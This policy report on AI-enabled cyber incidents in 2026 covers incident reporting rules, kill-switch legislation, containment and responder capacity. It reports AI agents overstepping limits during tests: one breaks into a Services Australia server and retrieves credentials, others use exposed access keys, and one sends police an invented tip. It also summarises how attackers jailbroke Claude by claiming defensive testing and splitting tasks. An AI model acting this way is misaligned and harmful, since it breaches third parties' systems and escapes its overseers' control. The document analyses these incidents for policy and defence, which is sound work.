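| *27 August* | *California's 15 days expire* | 69 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for public tip-offs | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia staff see the email | 84 |
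| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw | 88 |
| *18 September* | *72 hours expire for a victim under the 2022 US law* | 91 |
| 19 September | Prime minister's office and national cyber officials know | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime minister tells the public | 97 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the prime minister dated the break-in to 18 June. It took place between about four and five in the morning on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in California.

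OpenAI would have missed all of the hypothetical deadlines, the longest by two weeks. But even New York's 72-hour deadline would have cut only 26 days from the 83 that passed before the email. For the first 54 days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, and a deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that time. OpenAI found the break-in only because the Hugging Face incident in July led it to search back through billions of training and test runs. If it had been checking its agents' outside connections every few days, it would have had a warning nearly four weeks before Hugging Face announced its own break-in. A requirement to review tests within a set time would therefore have done more to speed up the report than a shorter reporting deadline.

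The 29 days between the internal record and the email are harder to excuse. OpenAI was sorting through a great many runs at the time to work out which ones had touched real systems. That explains why a full account was delayed, but not why OpenAI didn't make a short call to say that one of its models had been inside a government server.

The way OpenAI sent the notice then caused further delay. Its email arrived at 2.42 in the morning, described a "security vulnerability", and went to an inbox that staff check once a day. Services Australia has a security operations centre that works around the clock, but nobody had told its staff to expect anything. The wording probably mattered as much as the address, because staff treated the email as a tip about a flaw and spent several days confirming that the flaw existed. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, called the nature of the notification "unacceptable"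 (Mcguirk, 2026, *Australia's prime minister criticizes OpenAI over government website security breach*).

The government accepted some of the blame. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged the timing and method of OpenAI's report inadequate. It also found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks, so officials were slow to see that an agent acting without orders raised wider questions. This would explain why news of the break-in took nine days to get from the inbox to the prime minister's office.

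The first notice was also wrong about whether the model had accessed credentials, meaning passwords or access keys. OpenAI wrote on 10 September that its review had found no evidence of this. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) largely reproduces the company's public statement from the end of the month, which listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A victim that believes the first notice may not change its passwords. Early reports will often contain such mistakes, so a law should require developers to correct them within hours of finding them.

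### Which agents' actions to report

OpenAI might have had no legal duty to report the break-in. California's trigger was probably not met, because nobody died, the damage was far below $1 billion, and no one has shown that the agent deceived OpenAI when it broke into someone else's server. New York's law was not yet in force and probably would not have required a report either. The EU code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but the AI Act regulates models that companies put on the European market, and OpenAI had not released this one. Moran's bill comes closest to requiring a report, since a model that can hack a government server has shown a worrying ability. However, that report would have gone to Washington, and none of these rules requires the developer to tell the victim.

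OpenAI's September statement also described activity at three other Australian public bodies, and the company has since disclosed more, including an incident involving the New South Wales national parks service. The four cases in the statement show how hard it is to decide what counts as a reportable incident. At Services Australia, the model ran commands on the server, retrieved internal files and wrote new ones. In Victoria, agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a health reporting system, and OpenAI says it is unclear how much of what they retrieved should have been open to them. In New South Wales, a model used a crime-mapping tool that gives credentials to any visitor's browser, and retrieved system logs as well as statistics. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to bypass the access controls, and the data they retrieved appears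 to have been public.

The developer should tell the victim at once whenever an agent gets access to non-public parts of a third party's system, or changes anything there, even if no harm follows. This rule would cover the Services Australia case and probably the Victorian one, where an agent used a key that nobody had given it. Failed attempts could go into a regular summary. They are worth collecting because the failed attempt at the Institute came just before the successful one at Services Australia.

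Australia has not adopted any reporting trigger. The department's review recommended that the government *consider* compulsory reporting with deadlines, for misbehaving models as well as break-ins. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations, but there is no rule or start date yet. Information Age expects the episode to help the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

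### What only the developer can see

The strongest case for requiring AI developers to report incidents comes from an attack that people directed. Anthropic's November 2025 report on the Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude to attack about thirty organisations describes evidence that no victim had. The operators told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm, and they broke the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. People stepped in at only a few points, such as approving the move from scouting a network to exploiting it. Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work. A victim could at most have seen a fast and persistent intruder, while only Anthropic could see that the same accounts were behind all the attacks.

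Anthropic said that it closed the accounts and alerted victims and authorities during an investigation of about ten days, then published its findings roughly two months after first noticing the activity. Security researchers criticised the report for omitting the technical signs that would have let other organisations check whether the group had targeted them too. No law specified what the report had to include, and companies that decide for themselves tend to describe what they did rather than list signs that defenders can load into their tools.

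Developers can't see everything, however. At an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October, Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems by its models. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, adds that Orr could not say whether customers had used Claude on those systems, because of the company's "zero data retention" policy. A developer can't report on customers' work if it keeps no records of it, and the maker of an open-weight model can't report on what others do with the model. Victims will still have to report those attacks, so the 2022 law matters even though it wasn't written with AI in mind.

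Three days after the hearing, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder during a test. Anthropic took two months to detect and report this, so OpenAI is not the only company that has been slow to discover an incident.

### Too many reports

Companies' main objection to reporting laws is that they already file too many reports. In 2023, the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies with different forms and deadlines. A hospital under attack may have to file several of these reports while its computers are down and its staff are working on paper. This is a good argument for a single report that agencies share, as the 2022 law encourages.

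This objection is much weaker against a duty on AI developers, because there are so few of them. One company can run billions of tests, so there could be many incidents, but most of the work is in finding them, and describing a known one takes little time. If a company says it has too many break-ins to report each one separately, the authorities should know that.

### Legal exposure

OpenAI's disclosure led to a public rebuke from a prime minister, a parliamentary hearing and demands for regulation. Another company might conclude that saying nothing is safer. But the delay did at least as much damage as the break-in, since the agent reached no medical records and officials complained mainly about the months of silence. A reporting rule should not rely on companies to work that out.

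American aviation has handled this problem well since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others can report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power over their licences. NASA removes the names and publishes lessons from the reports. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally avoids the penalty, even if the FAA learns of it another way, but crimes and accidents do not qualify. NASA has received more than two million reports, probably far more than a body that punishes people would have received.

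This arrangement suits failed attempts by AI agents and other near misses, but not completed break-ins, where the victim needs to know who was responsible. The 2022 law works better for those cases because regulators cannot build a case on the report alone but can still use evidence they find elsewhere. Legislators should add a penalty for late reporting that is large enough to matter to a company with billions in revenue, which means more than California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

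### A government that leaks

Companies also doubt that officials can keep their reports safe. In January 2024 intruders got into a CISA system that held security assessments of chemical plants, although CISA found no evidence that they took anything. In October 2026 hacktivists obtained personnel records from the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, and attackers breached many federal agencies that autumn. A central store of reports explaining how AI agents get past defences would be an obvious target.

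The central body should collect less, so that a leak would do less harm. A first report needs only the victim, the time, the systems the agent touched and someone to call. Details of a flaw should go to the victim and to whoever can repair it, and reach the central body only after the patch is out. Transcripts can stay with the developer, under the same duty to preserve evidence that a review board would need. The central body would then hold a list of names and dates, and a leak would embarrass companies but teach an attacker very little.

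## Containing attacks that run at machine speed

Reporting an attack quickly helps only if somebody can act on the report before the intruders have finished. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (October 2026), some attackers using Artex went from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level access in less than three hours. Several organisations can interrupt such an attack, but some of their methods fail when the attackers run their own AI.

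### What three hours changes

The three-hour figure comes from "some cases" in one campaign by a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940. The group used Artex against hundreds of organisations, so this may be the campaign that CrowdStrike attributes to Vapor Panda. People still chose the targets and oversaw the work. Brett Leatherman, who heads the FBI's Cyber Division, repeated the figure in a late-November video, but the FBI did not say how common such speed was, as Otto (2026) notes in *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools*. Three hours probably shows what the tools can do against a weak target, and the average intrusion may take much longer.

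A three-hour intrusion is a serious problem for any organisation that nobody monitors at night. If a town's IT staff work from nine to five, Monday to Friday, there are 113 hours in the 168-hour week when such an intrusion could start and be over before anyone came in. About two-thirds of intrusions that began at random times would therefore finish before the staff saw anything, and attackers can raise that share by choosing when to start. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) warned in June that AI was cutting defenders' time to respond, in some cases from days or weeks to hours.

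AI also lets a small group attack many organisations at once, so many victims need help in the same week. Because it lowers the skill an attacker needs, very different attackers now use the same software. Otto reports that investigators have linked Artex to the breaches at the CIA, the Treasury and the College Board, the non-profit that runs American college entrance exams. Microsoft saw a group based in Cambodia use it against financial institutions, mainly in Southeast Asia. A responder who finds traces of Artex therefore can't tell whether the intruder is a spy who will stay quiet or a thief about to lock every file.

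The attackers' speed makes them easier to detect. According to the Canadian bulletin, sophisticated defenders can detect much of the current activity, but later attacks will probably be more targeted and harder to see.

### Who can stop an attack

| Means | Who controls it | Does it work against an open-weight model? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the attacker's account | The AI developer | No | Attackers can switch to another model |
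| Withdraw the attack software | Its author | No | Existing copies keep working |
| Shut down rented servers | The cloud provider | Yes | Attackers can move to another provider or to hijacked machines |
| Lock a victim's cloud accounts | The cloud provider or the victim | Yes | Locks out legitimate users too |
| Order patches or disconnection | The government | Yes | Binds few private companies |
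| Isolate machines or networks | The victim | Yes | Interrupts the victim's own services |

An AI developer can see an attack across many victims, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it closed the accounts of the Chinese group using Claude. The investigation took about ten days, so the closures limited the campaign but came too late to prevent the first intrusions. Developers cannot cut off a group this way if it runs an open-weight model on its own machines.

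Withdrawing the attack software did not prevent the worst of Black October. The developer of Artex stopped publishing its code on 8 October, but by then people had copied it more than 12,000 times, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026).

Cloud providers are better placed than developers to interrupt an attack, because an open-weight model still has to run somewhere. The Canadian advisory estimates that Artex accounted for about 46 percent of the AI attack infrastructure the Centre had identified worldwide, CyberStrikeAI for 28 percent and PentAGI for 14 percent. If the Centre can identify these servers from outside, it can also tell the companies that rent them out. Some providers ignore complaints, and a determined attacker can set up a new server quickly. Even so, losing a server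 in the middle of an intrusion delays the attacker and gives the victim more time to respond.

Governments can act quickly on their own networks. CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect SolarWinds' Orion on 13 December 2020, the day the attack became public. It has no such power over most private companies. Its shortest patching deadline under the June 2026 order is three days, while the fastest intrusions in the Canadian bulletin took three hours. Courts can sometimes authorize action on private systems. In April 2021, a federal judge let the FBI delete the intruders' access programs from hundreds of privately owned Microsoft Exchange servers. The FBI did this about six weeks after Microsoft disclosed the flaws, and it did not patch the servers.

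Victims can isolate their own systems without anyone else's permission, and this works whatever tools the attacker uses. But isolation can do more damage than the attack, as when Colonial shut its pipeline although the intruders had not reached the controls. European governments accepted a smaller disruption when they took websites offline because of the PHP flaws. A small water utility may not know which machines it can disconnect without stopping the water. Harry Thomas of the industrial security firm Frenos raised this problem in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), where he imagined one employee getting a government alert at two in the morning.

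### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had drafted the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) before OpenAI's disclosure of July 2026. A copy on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in and ten days before they introduced the bill.

The Act would require developers to report incidents and to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use that ability after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) lists the events that could justify an order, including a model that hides its abilities or evades a shutdown, a loss of control, and conduct that leads to at least ten deaths or $100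 million in damage.

The Act would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from advanced AI, and generally models that took at least $100 million of computing to develop. The department would update these definitions every year through CISA, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. Penalties could reach $20 million a day. At that rate, a company at the revenue threshold that defied an order would owe a year's AI revenue in fines after 25 days.

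Any company that runs its own model can presumably stop it already. The case for the Act is that the company may hesitate to stop a product its customers depend on, and that nobody has tested whether the controls work on a model that resists them. Rep. Ted Lieu also wants the government to have "clear authority and process". The White House had recently restricted models from OpenAI and Anthropic over security risks, and a statute with listed triggers would give companies more warning than restrictions announced without a statute. *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from Lieu's office, recounts his argument in August that closed-weight models were already hacking other companies. A shutdown order can reach these models because their developers keep the files to themselves.

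Luke O'Grady (2026), a policy analyst, makes the main argument against the Act in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*. He calls a mandated shutdown mechanism a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that attackers will look for. Banks, power grids and water systems are starting to use AI agents, so anyone who took control of the mechanism could shut down parts of all three. O'Grady also expects foreign governments to avoid American agents that Washington can disable. That worry is plausible, since Politico reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had just asked diplomats to counter talk of an American "kill switch".

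The comparison with the Clipper Chip is weaker. The chip, announced in 1993, encrypted telephone calls but gave the police a way to decrypt them. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T published a flaw that let users keep the encryption while locking the police out. O'Grady mistakenly writes that the flaw let unauthorised people exploit the police's access. If the Act fails in the same way as the chip, the people it is meant to control will escape it by stealing a model's files or using an open-weight model.

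The danger of misuse depends on how developers build the mechanism. Under the Act, the company would operate the switch and the government would send an order, so Homeland Security would not need a remote connection to the model. An attacker would have to break into the company's own controls, which already exist, or forge a convincing order. The company can guard against forgery by confirming each order with a known official through another channel. A genuine order could still do harm, because defenders use these models too. The Communications Security Establishment Canada, the country's signals intelligence agency, says it has built a system on two Anthropic models to write and test the rules that detect intruders. Shutting down either model during a wave of attacks would disable part of the defence. Orders should therefore start with the narrowest step that would work, such as cutting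 one agent's internet connection.

O'Grady's most damaging point is that the draft Act exempts incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. OpenAI was testing its models when they broke into Hugging Face. The sponsors presumably want companies to be able to provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without fear of a penalty, which is sensible, but the exemption should end when an agent reaches somebody else's system.

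The Act would have done little about autumn attacks such as Vapor Panda's, which used Chinese models. The bill also leaves CISA to decide which companies, models and incidents it covers, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). CISA has still not finished the reporting rule that Congress ordered in 2022. A shutdown power is worth having for unauthorised agent actions, where one company controls the agent, but it should not be treated as protection against hackers.

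### Deciding who may act

On 30 November the FBI began Countershift, a 90-day campaign about automated attacks. All 55 of its field offices are taking part until 1 March, with help from CISA and the NSA, and any organisation can join, from a Fortune 100 company to a police department. The campaign offers advice and quicker contact with the bureau's cyber teams. Caputo (2026), in *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks*, lists its six aims:

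- stop automated break-ins at the speed they happen
- protect the passwords and access keys built into software
- find harmful code hidden in trusted updates
- secure the organisation's own AI systems
- check the identity of applicants, employees and suppliers who ask for access
- keep essential services running during an attack

Organisations should decide in advance which protections can take effect automatically and who can approve a response that might interrupt an essential service, according to *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices* (Constantin, 2026). In its alert the same day, CISA similarly advised organisations to name the people who may carry out containment steps, and to approve and test those steps beforehand. It also recommended rehearsing attacks that involve AI tools and practising how to save evidence quickly. The Canadian bulletin suggests rehearsing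 for incidents that unfold in hours instead of days.

Most of the remaining advice, such as stronger login checks and fewer systems exposed to the internet, is older than the AI tools. It still applies if CISA is right that the tools exploit familiar weaknesses.

A sensible rule is to let software act alone only when a step is easy to undo. Locking an employee's account for ten minutes does little harm if the alarm was false, so software can do it without approval. Disconnecting a hospital's records system could hurt patients, so a person should decide, and that person has to be reachable at any hour.

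Countershift is less than a week old, so there is no evidence yet that it works. It builds on Operation Winter Shield, an earlier FBI awareness campaign about Chinese threats. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, said that "usually very little comes from" such campaigns because they reach people who already agree (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Examining FBI’s New “Countershift” Cyber Resilience Initiative*). He liked the recommendations and thought the FBI's involvement might help, but wanted money for towns that can't afford to follow them.

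Thomas and Louis Eichenbaum, an executive at the security firm ColorTokens whom Zurier also interviewed, separately asked for federal money for round-the-clock monitoring that small operators can share, and for regional teams of responders. Security firms would profit from both. But shared monitoring would cover the nights and weekends when a small utility has nobody watching, which more written guidance would not do. Those hours make up about three-quarters of the week if the utility's staff work from nine to five. Thomas also proposed a good test of the FBI's part, which is whether a fourth company hears about an attack in time to act after the bureau has seen it at three others. The FBI could measure how long that warning takes for every campaign it detects and publish the results in March.

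### A month with too many victims

Containment limits the damage in the first hours. Skilled people then need days or weeks to find out what the intruders did, remove them and rebuild the systems. A country can calculate whether it has enough of these people. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a country's response firms employ 600 responders who each work 20 days a month, for a total of 12,000 responder-days. If an average victim needs 60 of those days, the firms can help 200 victims a month. In an ordinary month 180 victims call, so the firms are 90 percent busy. If the number of victims then rises by half, to 270, the firms can't help 70 of them that month.

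| Invented month | Victims | Responder-days per victim | Responder-days available | Victims helped | Victims waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 180 | 60 | 12,000 | 180 | 0 |
| Surge | 270 | 60 | 12,000 | 200 | 70 |
| Surge, and each case takes a fifth more work | 270 | 72 | 12,000 | 167 | 103 |
| Surge, with 120 extra responders | 270 | 60 | 14,400 | 240 | 30 |
| Surge, with AI doing half the log analysis | 270 | 50 | 12,000 | 240 | 30 |
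| Surge, with a third of intrusions stopped early | 270 | 45 on average | 12,000 | 267 | 3 |

The firms had room for only 20 more victims a month, so a 50 percent rise in calls would leave about a quarter of victims waiting. If calls fell back to 180 the next month, the firms would need three and a half months to clear the queue, because they could take only 20 waiting victims a month. If calls stayed at 270, the queue would grow by another 70 every month.

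A reserve of 120 responders cuts the number of victims still waiting at the end of the month from 70 to 30 if it is ready on the first day, but only to 50 if it takes two weeks to arrive. The reserve does not shorten the queue if the reservists already work for the firms, because their employers can then help one fewer victim for each one the reservists help.

The AI row is based on the assumption that responders spend 20 of the 60 days reading logs and that AI halves this, saving 10 days per victim. That has the same effect as hiring 120 people. It is hard to save much more with AI that only reads logs, because the other 40 days go on work such as rebuilding machines and talking to managers. Stopping intrusions early does best here. For the last row, the assumption is that a third of the victims contain the attack before it spreads and then need only 15 responder-days each. Different invented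 numbers would change the ranking, but of these measures, only early containment reduces the harm as well as the queue.

### Where extra help would come from

The European Union's Cyber Solidarity Act set up a reserve of this kind, the Cybersecurity Reserve, made up of private response firms under contract. In August 2025 the European Commission gave ENISA €36 million over three years to run it. National authorities can request help for hospitals, power companies and other critical operators, and EU institutions can request it for themselves. If requests compete, priority goes to more severe incidents and those likely to spread across borders. Governments can use contracted time they don't need for tests and exercises.

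There is little public evidence about how often governments have used the reserve or how quickly help arrived. The regulation allows up to 48 hours to answer a request, so the reserve is for recovery and cannot interrupt a three-hour intrusion. It is also small. Spending all €12 million a year on responders, at a hypothetical price of €1,500 a day, would buy 8,000 responder-days, enough for about 133 of the example's victims a year across 27 countries.

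Its suppliers come from the same industry that was turning victims away in October. The contracts are worth having because they can put a hospital ahead of a richer customer, but they add capacity only if firms hire people to fulfil them. Strand told Zurier that organisations should hire now and give more jobs to recent graduates. Roy Katmor, whose company Orchid Security sells identity software, answered that firms cannot counter automated attacks "by simply hiring more people." Strand is probably right in the long term and Katmor in the short term, since a graduate hired in December will still need supervision from experienced responders in March. For this wave, AI has to save some of those responders' time.

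In the Canadian intelligence agency's system, for example, one AI agent writes a rule for detecting an attack, another runs versions of the attack in a test environment to see whether the rule catches them, and a human analyst reviews the result before anyone uses it. The agency says these stages typically take several hours to a week. Producing rules faster helps many organisations contain attacks early, which matters more than saving analysts' time.

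### How October 2026 compares

In the invented country, some victims have to wait for help if incidents rise by more than 11 percent. Nearly every firm that gave Reuters a figure for incidents reported a larger rise. Booz Allen Hamilton's 27 percent would leave 29 victims waiting, Kroll's 72 percent would leave about 110, and a doubling like Cisco's would leave 160. At Sophos, incidents were flat but billable hours rose 23 percent. In the example, that rise in hours would use up all the spare capacity and leave 17 victims waiting, even with no more attacks than usual.

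The refusals also fit the arithmetic. Sygnia's chief executive said the firm was already overworked when the calls of 29 October came, and a firm with no spare capacity has to refuse every new victim, even if attacks have risen only slightly. Palo Alto Networks described an "acute capacity crunch" across the industry. Firms need lulls to clear their queues, but the company's technology chief, Lee Klarich, told Reuters that while defenders normally see "ebb and flow", the attacks were "not really ebbing", as Claims Journal reports.

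False alarms also take up responders' time. On 30 October, *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) listed them with attacks and newly found flaws among the things overwhelming responders. In the example, 400 false alarms at three days each would use 1,200 responder-days, as many as helping 20 real victims.

The main reason for doubt is that Rapid7's extra cases were lower-level intrusions. If the 90 extra victims in the example needed only 20 days each, the surge would exceed capacity by 600 responder-days, the equivalent of 10 ordinary victims, which a little overtime would cover. Whether responders can absorb a surge therefore depends on how much work each new case takes. Of the firms Reuters surveyed, only Sophos gave a figure for hours. Governments deciding how large a reserve to fund should ask the other firms for theirs.

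## Preparing the structures before the event

Until February 2022, Ukrainian law required government data to be stored on servers inside the country. Parliament changed the law on 17 February, a week before Russia invaded, and the government then moved critical data and services to commercial clouds abroad. *Fighting AI with AI* (Baldoni, 2026) cites the move as an example of private companies helping to defend a country. If parliament had waited until the invasion to change the law, the government might not have moved the data in time.

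A government that expects AI-enabled attacks can prepare in a similar way. Most of the steps depend on earlier ones, so they have a natural order.

| Step | Why it comes at this point | What the United States has in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name the lead agency and its deputies | Somebody has to be responsible for the other steps | A 2016 directive and a 2016 plan |
| Settle legal powers | The lead must know what it can order and what it can only request | Orders to federal agencies; few powers over companies |
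| Sign data-access agreements with AI developers | Lawyers need weeks, and an attack may last hours | Voluntary early access to models; partial agreements |
| Fix the trigger for emergency action | Officials need data to tell when they have reached it | Six severity levels |
| Arrange money | The trigger can then release it | A $100 million fund whose powers expire in 2028 |
| Draft the bill or charter | The earlier steps show which powers are missing | Several bills, none of them law |
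| Rehearse | It tests everything above | Regular cyber exercises, few of them about AI |

### Who is in charge

Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama signed in July 2016, divides the federal response to a major cyber incident among three leads. The FBI pursues the attackers, the Department of Homeland Security (now through CISA) helps the victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence supplies intelligence. In a serious case they form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, as they did within days of the discovery of the SolarWinds attack. The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which CISA (2023) traces to the directive, adds roles for companies and state and local governments.

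The division makes sense because the FBI wants to preserve evidence while a victim wants its computers working again. But the directive predates both CISA and the post of National Cyber Director. In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence announced plans to fold the small office that had the intelligence role into other parts of the organisation.

Work on a new version of the plan had started by October 2023. CISA drafted it with companies and the National Cyber Director's office, published the draft in December 2024 and took comments until 14 February 2025. It was still a draft in November 2026, according to Matthews in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*. Even a finished version would have gaps, because the draft, CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2024), leaves specific issues and groups to further planning documents.

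The 2016 directive fits the events of 2026 badly in two ways. It treats several incidents as one significant incident only if they are *related*. October's attackers were apparently unconnected, so a wave of attacks like theirs can exhaust the country's responders without meeting the definition. The directive also assumes there is an attacker for the FBI to pursue, and it gives no agency the job of reaching a developer whose AI agent has broken into a system.

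Several agencies would like a larger role. In August the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making AI the seventeenth official critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as its lead agency. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, predicted a bureaucratic turf war over naming any lead agency for AI (Johnson 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). CSIS, a Washington think tank, saw signs of the same rivalry in the June 2026 executive order on AI and thought the rivalry could undermine the order (*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*).

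CISA should probably lead in helping victims regardless of what broke into their systems, since the cause is often unclear at first. The Commerce Department's AI standards centre could act as its deputy and deal with AI developers. The department responsible for an industry, such as Health and Human Services for hospitals or the Treasury for banks, should join the response when that industry is hit.

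Every lead also needs a stand-in outside its own network. Each of the three leads, or its parent department, suffered a breach in the autumn of 2026, and a plan that depends on their email may fail if the attack hits them too.

### Powers to act and records to act on

Neither CISA nor the FBI can order most companies to act, so much of the work falls to the companies themselves. Baldoni, a former head of Italy's national cybersecurity agency, suggests that governments set thresholds in advance, beyond which a provider could take narrow, reversible steps on systems it controls, such as revoking access or suspending an agent. Public authorities would handle anything more, and entering a foreign network would always need government approval.

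A White House memorandum of August 2026 uses a similar division for a different purpose. It allows vetted American companies to carry out specified surveillance of foreign criminal organisations, but each operation needs written government approval.

Most cloud providers and AI developers can already suspend customers under their contracts, but they have less protection if they suspend the wrong one. A short legal clause could shield a provider from liability if it acts in good faith under the published thresholds and quickly restores service after a mistake. Without it, a provider may spend the three hours of an attack consulting its lawyers about whether to act.

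The main recent addition to the government's arrangements with AI developers is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, after models such as Anthropic's Mythos had shown that AI could find and exploit serious software flaws. Under the order, the director of the NSA uses a classified test to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer jointly choose which partners, such as infrastructure operators, get early access. The order rules out compulsory licences.

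Thirty days is enough to learn what a model can do, but it is very little time to fix the flaws it finds. Two days after the order, Jack Cable, a former CISA adviser who now runs a security company, told a House subcommittee that Anthropic had disclosed 1,500 flaws found with Mythos and that only 6 percent had a fix (transcript in Hendrix 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). With about 1,400 flaws still open, the main benefit of early access is knowing which to fix first.

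The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis for legislators, notes that the scheme has a gap if a major developer declines to take part or if the definition of a covered model is too narrow. Collecting model details and threat data in federal systems also gives attackers another target. The order relies on existing budgets, and the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse it must run.

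The White House finished the detailed framework for early access in August but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September. A month later it was still secret. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. He called it a "de facto" licensing system. The government had already required Anthropic to suspend access to one model with advanced hacking abilities, so developers have some reason to doubt that the scheme is voluntary. Hospitals and allied governments also cannot base their emergency plans on rules they have not seen.

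Early access also doesn't secure the records that responders need after an agent breaks in. Earlier agreements with NIST covered access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but not from every leading developer. The leading developers also have separate information-sharing agreements with government agencies, according to Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group with its own sharing channel for six companies. A security memorandum that Trump signed three days after the order set an October deadline for a further partnership between developers and national security agencies, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

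A useful agreement would require the agency and the developer each to keep a duty officer on call at all hours. The agency would send the developer a list of server addresses and times, and the developer would reply within a few hours on whether its agents or customers had contacted them. The reply could be a yes or no, so the developer would not have to hand over customers' transcripts. The agreement should also set out what happens when the developer keeps no records of some customers' work, because a "no" would then be weak evidence that no contact occurred.

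### The trigger and the money

Federal officials grade cyber incidents from level 0, for an insignificant event, to level 5, for an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the government's stability or American lives. Incidents at level 3 or higher count as significant. The levels depend on expected harm, which officials don't know in the first hours, so they are tempted to wait for more information.

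A trigger works better when it is based on something officials can count. One could be 20 hospitals in at least three states turning away ambulances within a day because of computer failures. Another could be response firms under federal contract refusing more than a tenth of the victims who call them in a week. This second trigger would probably have been met in October 2026. Officials could apply either one without knowing who the attackers are or whether they used AI.

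Reaching the trigger should automatically release help and money, because offering help unnecessarily does little damage. Compulsory steps, such as ordering a company to suspend a service, should still need a named official's signature and should lapse after perhaps 30 days.

Congress has already created a fund of this kind. The infrastructure law of November 2021 set up the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund, with $20 million a year for five years. The Secretary of Homeland Security can use it after declaring a significant incident. To make that declaration, the secretary must find that other resources will probably not be enough. A declaration lasts up to 120 days and can be renewed by the secretary.

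At a hypothetical $2,000 a day, $100 million would buy 50,000 responder-days, enough for about 830 victims needing 60 days each. That would make a real difference, but there are obstacles. The law that created the fund refers to *related* incidents, and the last yearly instalment was for the budget year that ended in September 2026. The secretary's power to make a declaration expires in November 2028, and no secretary made one publicly in the fund's first three years. Congress should drop the word "related" and let the secretary sign contracts with responders before an emergency.

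### How CISA lost a third of its staff

Preparations decay if nobody maintains them. Both parties supported CISA when Congress created it in 2018. In 2020 its first director, Chris Krebs, said the presidential election had been secure, and Trump dismissed him. Republicans also objected to the agency's work on election misinformation.

By April 2025 the new administration was planning to remove about 1,300 people from CISA, including about half of its full-time staff (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025, *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA*). It asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by $495 million, and Congress reduced the cut to around $300 million (McKay, 2026, *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*). By August 2026 nearly 1,000 people had left, some dismissed and others by choice (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation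 into impact of CISA staffing cuts*).

Some of those who left had been running a programme almost alone, including David Stern, the driving force behind an important system for warning organisations about ransomware. Lisa Einstein became CISA's first chief AI officer in August 2024, after helping to run the first government-industry exercise on AI incidents, according to Axios' *CISA names first-ever chief AI officer* (2024). She left in 2025 and the agency did not replace her. Anthropic gave other agencies early access to Mythos, but not CISA. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) quotes an industry source who said the cuts had made it harder to know whom to share threat intelligence with.

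In late August 2026, about a month before the autumn wave, CISA stopped offering six kinds of free security assessment to infrastructure operators, calling the assessments redundant. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis told McKay about small water utilities with a dozen employees, one of whom does cybersecurity in his spare time. Those utilities are the least able to buy an assessment elsewhere.

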